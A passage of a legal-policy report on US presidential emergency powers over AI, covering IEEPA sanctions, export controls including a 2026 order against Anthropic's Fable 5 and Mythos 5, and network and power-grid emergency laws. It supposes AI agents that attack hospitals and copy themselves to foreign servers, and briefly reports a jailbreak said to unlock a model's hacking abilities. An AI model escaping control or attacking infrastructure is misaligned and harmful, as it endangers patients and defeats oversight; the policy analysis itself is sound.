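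The president can also use IEEPA to restrict foreigners' use of American computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the 2015 cyber emergency that would make US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreign transactions that could lead to the training of a powerful model usable for cyberattacks. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the proposal drew much less opposition than Biden's reporting rules for US developers, partly because presidents have more authority over foreigners. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration issued new rules on remote access to advanced US chips, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

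### Restraining a developer through its foreign business

A president could try to restrain a US developer by restricting its dealings with foreigners. Frontier developers sell to customers worldwide, employ many foreign researchers and have taken money from foreign investors. Each of those relationships involves property in which a foreigner has an interest, at least under Treasury's interpretation.

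The simplest order would forbid a developer from selling access to a dangerous model to customers in certain countries, or to anyone abroad. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a milder version, requiring US developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions outside the country. Domestic users could benefit too, because a developer usually serves the same model everywhere and would probably fix a fault that blocked foreign sales rather than keep a worse version for Americans.

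A president could also conceivably order AI developers not to hire foreigners. President Biden's February 2024 order on sensitive personal data, made under IEEPA, directed agencies to restrict transfers of that data to certain countries, including transfers through employment agreements. A president could argue by analogy that a developer must not give nationals of those countries access to its model weights. A ban on employing them at all would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the Constitution protects foreigners who live in the United States and Congress has passed detailed laws on who may work there.

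The bluntest option would be to freeze the developer's own property. Treasury has done this to American organisations, mostly charities that it accused of supporting foreign terrorists. The Act covers property in which a foreign national has "any interest", which, read literally, might include a developer's data centre if a foreign fund owned some of the developer's shares. But the Act also requires the freeze to deal with the foreign threat, and an ordinary investor does not pose one. In 2009 a federal court in Ohio held that Treasury had seized the assets of KindHearts, a US charity, under the Fourth Amendment when it froze them during an investigation. Such a seizure normally requires probable cause and a warrant. The Ninth Circuit later reached a similar conclusion in another charity's case. A developer would quickly cite both rulings to challenge a freeze.

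In June 2025, President Trump amended the 2015 cyber order so that Treasury can use it only against foreign persons. His administration said this would prevent misuse against domestic political opponents. Treasury therefore could not use the order against a US developer whose AI agents attacked hospitals, though Trump or a successor could reverse the change by signing another order.

### The exemption for information, and the app cases of 2020

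Section 1702(b) bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994, after Treasury interpreted it narrowly. It covers commercial and free material in any format, including films, artworks, CD-ROMs and news feeds. A separate exemption protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

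Courts relied on the exemptions to block President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. In August 2020 he issued orders under IEEPA against TikTok and WeChat, two Chinese-owned apps, citing the danger that China would collect Americans' data. The Commerce Department then listed the transactions it would forbid, starting with new downloads. The list did not include posting videos, but on 27 September Judge Carl Nichols in Washington, D.C., suspended the ban on downloads, holding that it would indirectly regulate the videos and messages that people exchanged on TikTok. *TikTok v. Trump and the Uncertain Future of National Security Based Restrictions* (2023) explains that his reading put everyday user data and TikTok content within the exemptions. A judge in Pennsylvania reached a similar result in October in a case that TikTok creators brought.

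Judge Laurel Beeler in California suspended the WeChat ban on First Amendment grounds on 19 September, a day before it was due to begin. Many Chinese-speaking Americans had no practical substitute for the app, and she found serious questions about whether the ban restricted much more speech than the government's security concerns required. President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled. Congress passed a new statute in 2024 to force TikTok's sale, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

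It is unclear whether model weights are "informational materials". The developer would argue that weights are a file of numbers that a person can copy to a disk, and that the exemption covers "any information" regardless of format. The government would answer that the statute's examples are things people read, watch or listen to, whereas weights make a computer do things, which could include taking down a hospital network. The government's argument fits the examples better, but the developer's fits the general wording, which Congress deliberately broadened.

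The exemption does not protect exports that the government already controls, for national security or certain other purposes, under an export law that Congress has since replaced. If the Commerce Department had put a model's weights under export control before the crisis, the president's lawyers could argue that IEEPA applies to them, though they would have to explain why the reference to the replaced law still counts. Because export controls of this kind generally do not cover published software, a developer that planned to release its weights openly would have the strongest claim to the exemption, even though an open release is the hardest kind to reverse.

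A second difficulty with an open release is whether the weights count as property in which a foreigner has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that Treasury could not sanction certain programs belonging to Tornado Cash, a service for hiding cryptocurrency transactions, because nobody could own, change or control them and so they were not "property" under IEEPA. Open weights are more like property, since the developer normally keeps the copyright and sets licence terms. But before a foreigner downloads them, it is hard to identify a foreign interest in a file that an American company has put on an American server.

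The government would have a better case against selling access to a model over the internet than against publishing its weights. The developer is selling a service, and the customer never receives the weights. Treasury's sanctions rules have long exempted only material that already exists in finished form, and the model's answers do not exist until the customer asks for them. A court that followed TikTok closely might still object, because a ban on the service would stop foreigners from receiving information. A president could probably make a developer cut off foreign subscribers for a time, but would probably fail to stop it from publishing weights.

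### Finding a foreign source for a domestic accident

All these restrictions require a foreign threat. In the domestic-accident case, the developer, its agents and the hospitals are all American, so the president would have difficulty identifying one.

The Center for American Progress suggests exploring whether a model's dependence on foreign-made chips could meet the Act's requirement that a threat have a substantial foreign source. Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips, so the argument would cover almost every frontier model. That breadth is a weakness, because if a foreign component were enough, the requirement would exclude almost nothing in a modern economy. The danger also comes from how the agents behave, which would be the same if their chips were made in the United States.

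The president would have a better argument if the agents had copied themselves to servers in other countries and were attacking the hospitals from there, because a substantial part of the threat would then lie abroad. He could order US companies to stop paying for those servers or sending data to them, which might help contain the agents. But this would still not give him power over the developer's laboratory.

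Courts have been very reluctant to question a president's finding that a threat exists, but they may be more willing to ask whether his order deals with that threat. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade struck down tariffs President Trump had imposed over drug trafficking, partly because taxing lawful imports did not deal with fentanyl smuggling. The higher courts decided the case on other grounds, so the question remains open. A developer could make the same argument against an order that cited foreign chips to justify stopping a domestic training run.

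### The tariff ruling

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA's power to "regulate" the "importation" of property does not include the power to impose tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used IEEPA to impose tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican imports and at least 10 percent on goods from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point.

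In the part of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that all six justices in the majority joined, Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that regulating something does not ordinarily mean taxing it. The government could not name any statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the president's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional. In the Act's almost 50 years, no earlier president had found a tariff power in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) notes that the decision affirmed a lower court's ruling against both sets of tariffs.

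The six divided over the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to point to clear authorisation from Congress when it claims a power of great economic and political significance. A merely plausible reading of vague words isn't enough. The Court used the doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from forcing a national move away from coal power, and in 2023 to stop President Biden from cancelling $430 billion of student debt. In the 2023 case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett illustrated the doctrine with the example of a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. Taken literally, the instruction covers a trip to an out-of-town amusement park, but no sensible babysitter would think the parent meant that.

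| Justices | Were the tariffs lawful? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | "Regulate" does not include taxing, and the major questions doctrine demands clear authorisation that IEEPA lacks |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Ordinary reading of the statute is enough, without the doctrine |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | The power to regulate imports includes tariffs, and the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs |

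Only three justices applied the doctrine to IEEPA, and even they disagree about what it is. Justice Neil Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's powers from the executive, while Barrett considers it part of reading words in context. Roberts, writing for the three, rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes should be exempt. He accepted that Congress may want to give presidents wide discretion in foreign affairs, but relied on the fact that the Constitution gives the tariff power to Congress alone.

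### What the ruling means for AI controls

All six justices in the majority agreed that IEEPA's verbs cover sanctions on foreigners and "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and they gave blocked imports and prohibited transactions as examples. The opinion therefore gives little support to the fear, which some lawyers held before the decision, that it would weaken sanctions. *Tariffs and sanctions* (Smith and Toussaint, 2026) had warned that measures against economies as large as China's might need the same clear authorisation because of their vast economic and political significance. A freeze on the state that stole the weights would be an ordinary use of the Act, as would an order telling a US cloud company to stop serving that state.

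The same passage helps a president who wants to stop a US developer from selling a dangerous model abroad, since the developer is a domestic actor engaged in foreign commerce. The Court declined to define the full extent of the power, and the exemption for information would still apply. But a short ban on one model's foreign sales would look far more like past sanctions than like a worldwide tariff.

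The president could not lawfully use IEEPA to make a developer pay the government a share of its foreign revenue in return for keeping its foreign customers. IEEPA does not authorize him to raise money, and the Constitution forbids a tax on exports under any statute.

A licensing system for AI training would probably fail too. No president has used IEEPA that way, and a rule deciding which American companies may build the most valuable technology in the economy is significant enough to trigger the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would require clear authorisation from Congress, which IEEPA doesn't provide. Justice Elena Kagan and the two justices who joined her have often read emergency powers generously, as Gorsuch complained in his concurrence, but IEEPA covers only property in which there is a foreign interest. The three dissenters wanted to give the president more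 room in foreign affairs, but a domestic training run would be hard to classify as foreign affairs.

The uncertain cases between these two include a ban on releasing weights that foreigners could download and a safety test for every model sold abroad. An article in Lawfare applies Gorsuch's approach to export controls and limits on foreign investment, and concludes that the doctrine may be more fragile than the result in the tariff case suggests. A president would have a better chance in court with a narrow order, such as one that named one model, followed a documented foreign theft and expired after 30 days, than with a permanent rule for the industry. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the holding as one about peacetime tariffs, so if a foreign attack led to armed conflict, the government would argue that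 wartime is different.

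## Licences for chips, models and foreign staff: export controls

The Commerce Department can restrict exports without a declared emergency or the foreign-threat finding that IEEPA requires. On 12 June 2026, it used this authority to require Anthropic, a US developer, to get a licence before any foreign person used its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off every user within hours, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July.

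Congress wrote the law behind this order mainly to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign armies. Commerce used it to take an American model off the domestic market very quickly, but probably exceeded its authority in doing so.

### The Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is permanent, unlike the Defense Production Act (DPA), so presidents no longer need to renew an emergency under IEEPA to keep export controls in force. They did this for most of the period from 1994 to 2018, when an older export statute had lapsed.

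Commerce applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover nearly all American goods, software and technology. Most exports need no licence. Whether one is required depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. An advanced AI chip is on the control list, so it needs a licence to go to China. An ordinary office computer can go to most countries without one, unless the buyer is on the Entity List, Commerce's register of restricted companies and individuals. The Institute for Law & AI also describes "catch-all" controls, which apply even to unlisted items if the exporter knows they will help someone build missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

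The Defense, State and Energy departments can review licence applications alongside Commerce, and the agencies normally have 90 days to decide or to send a dispute to the president. A new licence requirement would therefore work much like a ban in the first weeks of a crisis. After that, officials could use it to bargain over how a company behaves, because Commerce can attach conditions to a licence.

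A committee of officials from several departments adds names to the Entity List by majority vote. It needs specific facts that give reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens or may threaten US security or foreign policy. In December 2022 Commerce listed a group of Chinese AI chip companies with close ties to the military. After the attack on the power grid, the committee could list the laboratory that received the stolen weights, and American suppliers would need a licence to sell it any item the listing covers.

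The regulations also cover some goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can need a US licence if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Taiwan's advanced chip factories depend on all three, so Commerce can block a shipment from Taiwan to China even though a DPA rated order has no force in Taiwan. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security extended this approach to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In 2023 the American company Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over hard drives it made abroad and sold to the Chinese company Huawei.

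The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. A wilful violation can bring a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Commerce can also bar a company from exporting at all. If it expects an imminent violation, it can do so for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company.

### Rules that take effect before public comment

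Congress exempted export controls from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and consider comments before issuing a final one. This matters a lot when companies can redesign a product faster than an agency can finish a rule.

After Commerce restricted advanced chips in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to fit under the limits and sold the new versions to China. A year later Commerce restricted those too, and waived a 30-day waiting period so that the rule took effect within days. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said of companies that redesign chips this way, "I'm going to control it the very next day," according to the Institute for Law & AI.

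Commerce still often asks for public comments, but it can do so after a rule takes effect. Its newest chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

### "Is informed" letters

Commerce can act faster still by writing to one company. Several parts of the regulations require a licence once Commerce "informs" an exporter that a transaction poses an unacceptable risk of reaching a forbidden user or use. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once and binds only the company that receives it. Officials do not have to publish it, and they can give it orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days.

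On 26 August 2022, Commerce sent Nvidia such a letter about sales of its best chips to China and Russia. The general rule followed six weeks later.

The 2025 letters covered chips that complied with the published rules. Commerce measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main threshold on the control list was 4,800. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 2,370.

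On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia told investors six days later and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. AMD, its main US rival, faced a similar requirement for its MI308 chip and estimated the possible cost at about $800 million.

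The administration reversed course within months. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. That price was legally doubtful, because the Act forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application and the Constitution forbids taxing exports. Also in July, as part of a trade truce with China, Commerce withdrew letters it had sent in May to the main suppliers of chip-design software. The lack of procedure makes such letters useful in an emergency, but also easy to use as leverage in an unrelated negotiation.

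### Foreign staff at American developers

Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee in an American laboratory can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law treats it as an export to the country where the employee most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States, so an Indian engineer with a green card can work on the technology without a licence, but a colleague on a temporary visa may need one.

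Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights are the clearest fit for export controls. But he warns that controlling them could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and in the long run could drive away the foreign talent American developers depend on.

After the hospital accident, a letter about weights might slow the developer's work considerably but would not stop it, because citizens and permanent residents could continue training the next model. If the people who best understood the escaped agents were on temporary visas, the letter could also slow the repair. Commerce could exempt those people only if it knew who they were.

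### The order against Fable 5

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes an order that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed and Anthropic received on Friday 12 June. It required a licence to export or transfer two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had released the models days earlier. Fable 5 was available to the general public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only selected organisations could use it.

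Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. It had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. This was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

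The administration said it acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos through Fable 5. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused, according to Rozenshtein.

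Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gave a very different account. The company said that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic said that the standard used to recall its product, which had hundreds of millions of users, would stop nearly all new releases if applied to everyone.

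Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right about the danger. Amazon had little reason to invent a problem, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. But if other models could do the same thing, it is hard to see why the order named only one company. The letter does not help settle the question, because it did not mention cybersecurity.

Commerce narrowed the order on 26 June, letting certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and restoring access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. In a 30 June letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Commerce dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc,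 2026). Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The government had therefore obtained safety concessions from a developer in less than three weeks, without a statute setting safety standards for AI. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that officials fall back on blunt tools like this one because the country has no trusted process for evaluating models and no proportionate remedies. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

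### Whether using a model is an export

The order was weakest in its treatment of ordinary users. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might claim to control, each of which would justify a different kind of order.

| What counts as the export | Who would need permission | Main difficulty for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
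| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain, for example, working attack code | Most answers are harmless, so a full ban needs proof that the filters fail |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce has long treated remote use of software as a service and not an export |

The deemed-export rule requires a "release" that reveals the technology. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question sees the answer but not the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which Commerce said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce took a similar view of software that customers use over the internet. The House evidently saw a gap in the law, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control such access.

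The government could reply that access to an AI model gives away more than access to ordinary software, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Giving someone access to a model they could distill seems no closer to a release under the rule than giving them object code.

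Treating dangerous answers as the export avoids this problem, because the user does receive them. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for a cyberweapon. That definition would support an order to block certain answers. But Commerce's letter named the two models as a whole and identified no controlled item that they helped people make.

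The two provisions that Commerce cited also fit the letter poorly. Section 744.22 of the regulations concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foigners from every country. Section 4817 of Title 50 helps the government because it allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and mentions informing a person that he needs a licence. But those controls are for technologies identified through an interagency process with public comment. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had no interagency review and needed none.

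Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond what the law allowed. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. On the arguments above, a court would probably find that Commerce could control the weights but not every foreigner's use of the model. But a developer facing heavy penalties would usually obey an order before challenging it, and a short order might end before a judge decided that question.

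A president could use the same kind of letter after the hospital accident to take a dangerous model off the market the same evening. American users would lose access only if the developer could not check users' nationality. If developers build such checks to avoid another shutdown, a future letter would cut off only foreigners.

### Openly released models

A developer can usually rely on the exclusion for published software if it posts its model's weights for anyone to download, but not if it keeps them private, even if millions of people use the model. Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion might protect Fable 5 because so many people use it, but wide use of a service is different from wide distribution of the software.

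Commerce could narrow the exclusion for published information. It has already done so for computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use to make a gun, which can need a licence even when they have been posted online. Commerce could make a similar exception, without seeking public comment first, for model weights that give substantial help with attacks on critical infrastructure. The exception would have to come before the weights are released, because a licence requirement does nothing about copies already downloaded. A developer could also challenge it as a restriction on speech.

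### The withdrawn rule on model weights

The United States briefly had a specific export rule for model weights. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined worldwide controls on advanced chips with a new control-list entry, 4E091, for model weights. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's reporting order. It excluded models with published weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, because controlling them would have achieved little.

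The rule also applied the foreign direct product approach to weights, so a model trained abroad on controlled American chips could have needed a US licence. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said burdened companies and damaged relations with allies.

The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new chip rule removed both the entry and its foreign direct product rule. A developer can therefore send private weights to most countries without a licence, but still needs one for some destinations, purposes and users, such as companies on the Entity List.

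A president who wanted to keep model weights in the country during a crisis would need a new export control. A letter would be the quickest way to restrict one developer. For the whole industry, Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category that Commerce keeps for items it has not yet put on the permanent list. Commerce used this category in January 2020 for software that helps train neural networks to analyse aerial and satellite images. Other developers would also learn from a published entry which abilities had worried the government, which they did not learn from the letter to Anthropic.

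### Chip controls in late 2026

Controls on chips are much better established. Companies need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to businesses based there. Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that since November 2023 the rule has also covered firms with a parent company in those countries, wherever the firms operate. An order from a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore needs a licence too.

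Licensing policy has been less strict than the licence requirement suggests. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of some chip exports to China, including Nvidia's H200, which Commerce had previously expected to refuse. Exporters must show, among other conditions, that the sales will not reduce supply to American customers. This condition is the closest export controls come to mobilisation. After an attack, Commerce could refuse licences to keep more chips available at home, but the government would still need money or a rated order to get them.

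The November rule deals with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. It requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies that are based, or have a parent, in an embargoed country or Macau. Suppose the cloud provider in the earlier example also has a data centre in Malaysia, where each chip performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so has a TPP of 16,000. The rule would apply once Chinese customers could use more than 750 of these chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure for Nvidia's H100.

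Providers cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between sites that work as one, because the rule counts linked data centres together, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A data centre that was already providing this much computing to such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to future chips. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media.

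The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. If a data centre bought chips for local hospitals and later rents them to a Chinese developer, it may need permission for the change, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies now also generally need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Commerce thinks buyers there may pass them on. Qualifying American companies can avoid this licence requirement by reporting their shipments.

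Licences are still available for the newly restricted data centres. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that Commerce will decide these applications case by case. The president could therefore tighten the controls after an attack by having Commerce refuse every pending application the next morning, or inform a chip supplier that a particular data centre posed too great a risk.

Export controls would not quickly stop a foreign state that had stolen a model's weights. The state's existing chips would keep working, and Commerce would depend partly on foreign companies to discover and report who was renting their chips. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one, so the state could stay below the 750-chip limit. Sanctions under IEEPA have no such threshold, so they would be more useful against these smaller rentals.

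## Closing networks and directing electricity: communications and power-grid emergencies

AI agents need working networks and electricity, so a president trying to contain an accident might cut off either. Two laws from the 1930s give the president some power to do this. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of communications facilities, and the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy redirect electricity in an emergency. Orders under either law could take effect within hours. But the president can close or take over cables only during a war or threat of war, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court limited the Secretary's main emergency authority over electricity to urgent risks to the grid.

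### Section 706 clause by clause

Section 706 appears in Title 47 (Telecommunications) of the U.S. Code as section 606, "War powers of President". It grants four powers, each with its own trigger. The rules mentioned in the table are those of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telephone companies.

| Power | Trigger | What the president can do | Payment to owners | End date |
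|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | A war in which the United States is engaged | Make carriers send essential defense messages first | None stated | End of the war |
| Protection | The same | Use the armed forces to stop people physically obstructing communications | None stated | End of the war |
| Radio | A proclamation of war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve US neutrality | Suspend or amend FCC rules, close stations, or have a government department use or control them | Just compensation for use or control | None fixed |
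| Wire | A proclamation of war or threat of war involving the United States | The same, for wire facilities | Just compensation for use or control | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress says so |

The president can use only the radio power in an ordinary national emergency. The wire power requires a "threat of war," which the Act does not define. A court would hesitate to overrule a president who called a foreign attack on the power grid a threat of war, but a failed test at an American company would be much harder to describe that way.

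The statute lets Congress end the wire power early by concurrent resolution, which the president does not sign, but this check probably no longer works. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't bind the executive without sending the president a measure he can veto.

The priority power covers only "carriers", broadly the companies that the Act regulates like telephone operators. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that broadband providers are not carriers when they sell internet access, so the power may not cover any internet traffic. Hospitals would not need the power, because a peacetime FCC programme lets them enrol important lines in advance, and telephone companies must then repair those lines first.

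The protection clause would not help against hackers or AI agents, because it covers only physical force and threats of it.

If the government uses or controls a network, the president decides what payment is fair. An owner who disagrees gets 75 percent of that amount and can sue for more. If the president offers $80 million and the owner thinks $120 million is fair, the owner receives $60 million at once and has to sue for the other $60 million. The section does not provide compensation when the president only closes a facility. Its owner would have to argue that the closure took property under the Fifth Amendment.

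### Government control in 1918 and 1941

In July 1918, with telegraph workers threatening to strike, Congress let President Wilson take control of the country's telephone and telegraph systems. The Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, ran them from 1 August 1918 until the end of July 1919. Company managers mostly stayed in their jobs and the lines stayed open, but Burleson became responsible for prices and wages. He raised long-distance rates, and in April 1919 thousands of telephone operators in New England went on strike over pay.

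South Dakota challenged the new rates, and its case reached the Supreme Court as *Dakota Central Telephone v. South Dakota* (1919). The Court refused to consider whether conditions had justified taking control, because it regarded that as a matter for the president. A president using the wire power today would cite that decision.

Wilson's authority over wire systems later lapsed, and a congressional report on the bill that created today's wire power noted that the president no longer had any such authority. Congress passed the bill in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

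A president seems to have used the radio power at least once, although the Institute for Law & AI writes that none ever has. The Code lists an order of 10 December 1941 on the use and control of radio stations, which President Truman revoked in 1947. There is no precedent, however, for using section 706 against computers.

### Whether a data centre is a "facility"

The case for covering data centres starts with the FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934), which defines wire communication as sending "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection. The definition also includes the facilities, apparatus and services incidental to sending them, such as receiving and forwarding messages. Optical fibre is plainly a similar connection. A cloud service that carries email or video calls receives and forwards messages, so government lawyers could argue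 that its data centre is a facility for wire communication.

A cloud company would reply that its data centre mainly stores and processes information, and customers use a network only to reach it. Since 1996 the Communications Act has distinguished telecommunications from "information services", which store and process data. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, because a power to close any building with a computer and a cable connection would cover most of the economy.

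The cloud company has the better argument about a data centre that only trains models, because nearly all of the centre's traffic stays inside the building. The government's argument is stronger for internet backbone cables, the stations where undersea cables come ashore, and the exchanges where networks connect. The public internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, so a president who wanted to close it would have to send orders to many companies. Orders to the largest carriers alone would still disconnect most people.

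The radio power clearly covers mobile phone masts. It also covers any device that emits radio waves between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". The Institute for Law & AI suggests that many modern computers technically fit this description, but doubts that courts would accept the argument. They probably shouldn't, because Congress added the language in 1951 to deny enemies signals they could navigate by, and servers are not useful for navigation from five miles away. The institute also points out that many data centres send their data through optical fibre, which makes the radio power less likely to cover them.

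After the hospital accident, the president could declare an emergency and close every mobile network in the city, but he could not use section 706 to cut the fibre cable into the developer's data centre unless he also proclaimed a threat of war.

### The "internet kill switch" debate

In June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill that would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order operators of critical infrastructure to take protective measures for 30 days at a time. Opponents called it an "internet kill switch". Lieberman strengthened their case when he said on television that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that the United States needed the same ability.

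The sponsors answered that section 706 already gave the president a broader power, since he could close wire facilities without first notifying Congress, and that their bill was a more precise replacement. Civil liberties groups replied that the bill did not clearly rule out cutting off lawful speech. In January 2011 the Egyptian government disconnected nearly all of the country's internet during mass protests, which made that fear much easier to explain. In February the senators introduced a new version, which stated that no federal officer could shut down the internet. Congress passed neither bill.

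The sponsors were right that the text of section 706 is broader than their bill was. But a president who relied on wording from 1942 to close internet networks would take a large legal risk, and a modern statute with a clear procedure would have reduced it. The bill's opponents therefore had reason to worry that it would make a shutdown more likely.

### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary of Energy order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity, and to connect their equipment temporarily. He can do this during a war, or when he determines that an emergency exists because of a shortage of electricity, a sudden increase in demand or "other causes". According to the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation*, he can act without notice or a hearing. He does not need a presidential declaration. If the companies can't agree on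 who pays, the government can settle the terms after the order takes effect.

An order that may conflict with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it repeatedly. Other orders have no fixed time limit, but any connections they require must be temporary.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* counts 39 events that led to such orders between 2000 and 1 October 2026, 23 of them caused by weather. The shortest order it lists applied for four hours on each of two days during a Texas heatwave in 2023. The longest series, which kept two coal-fired units in Virginia available, lasted from June 2017 to March 2019.

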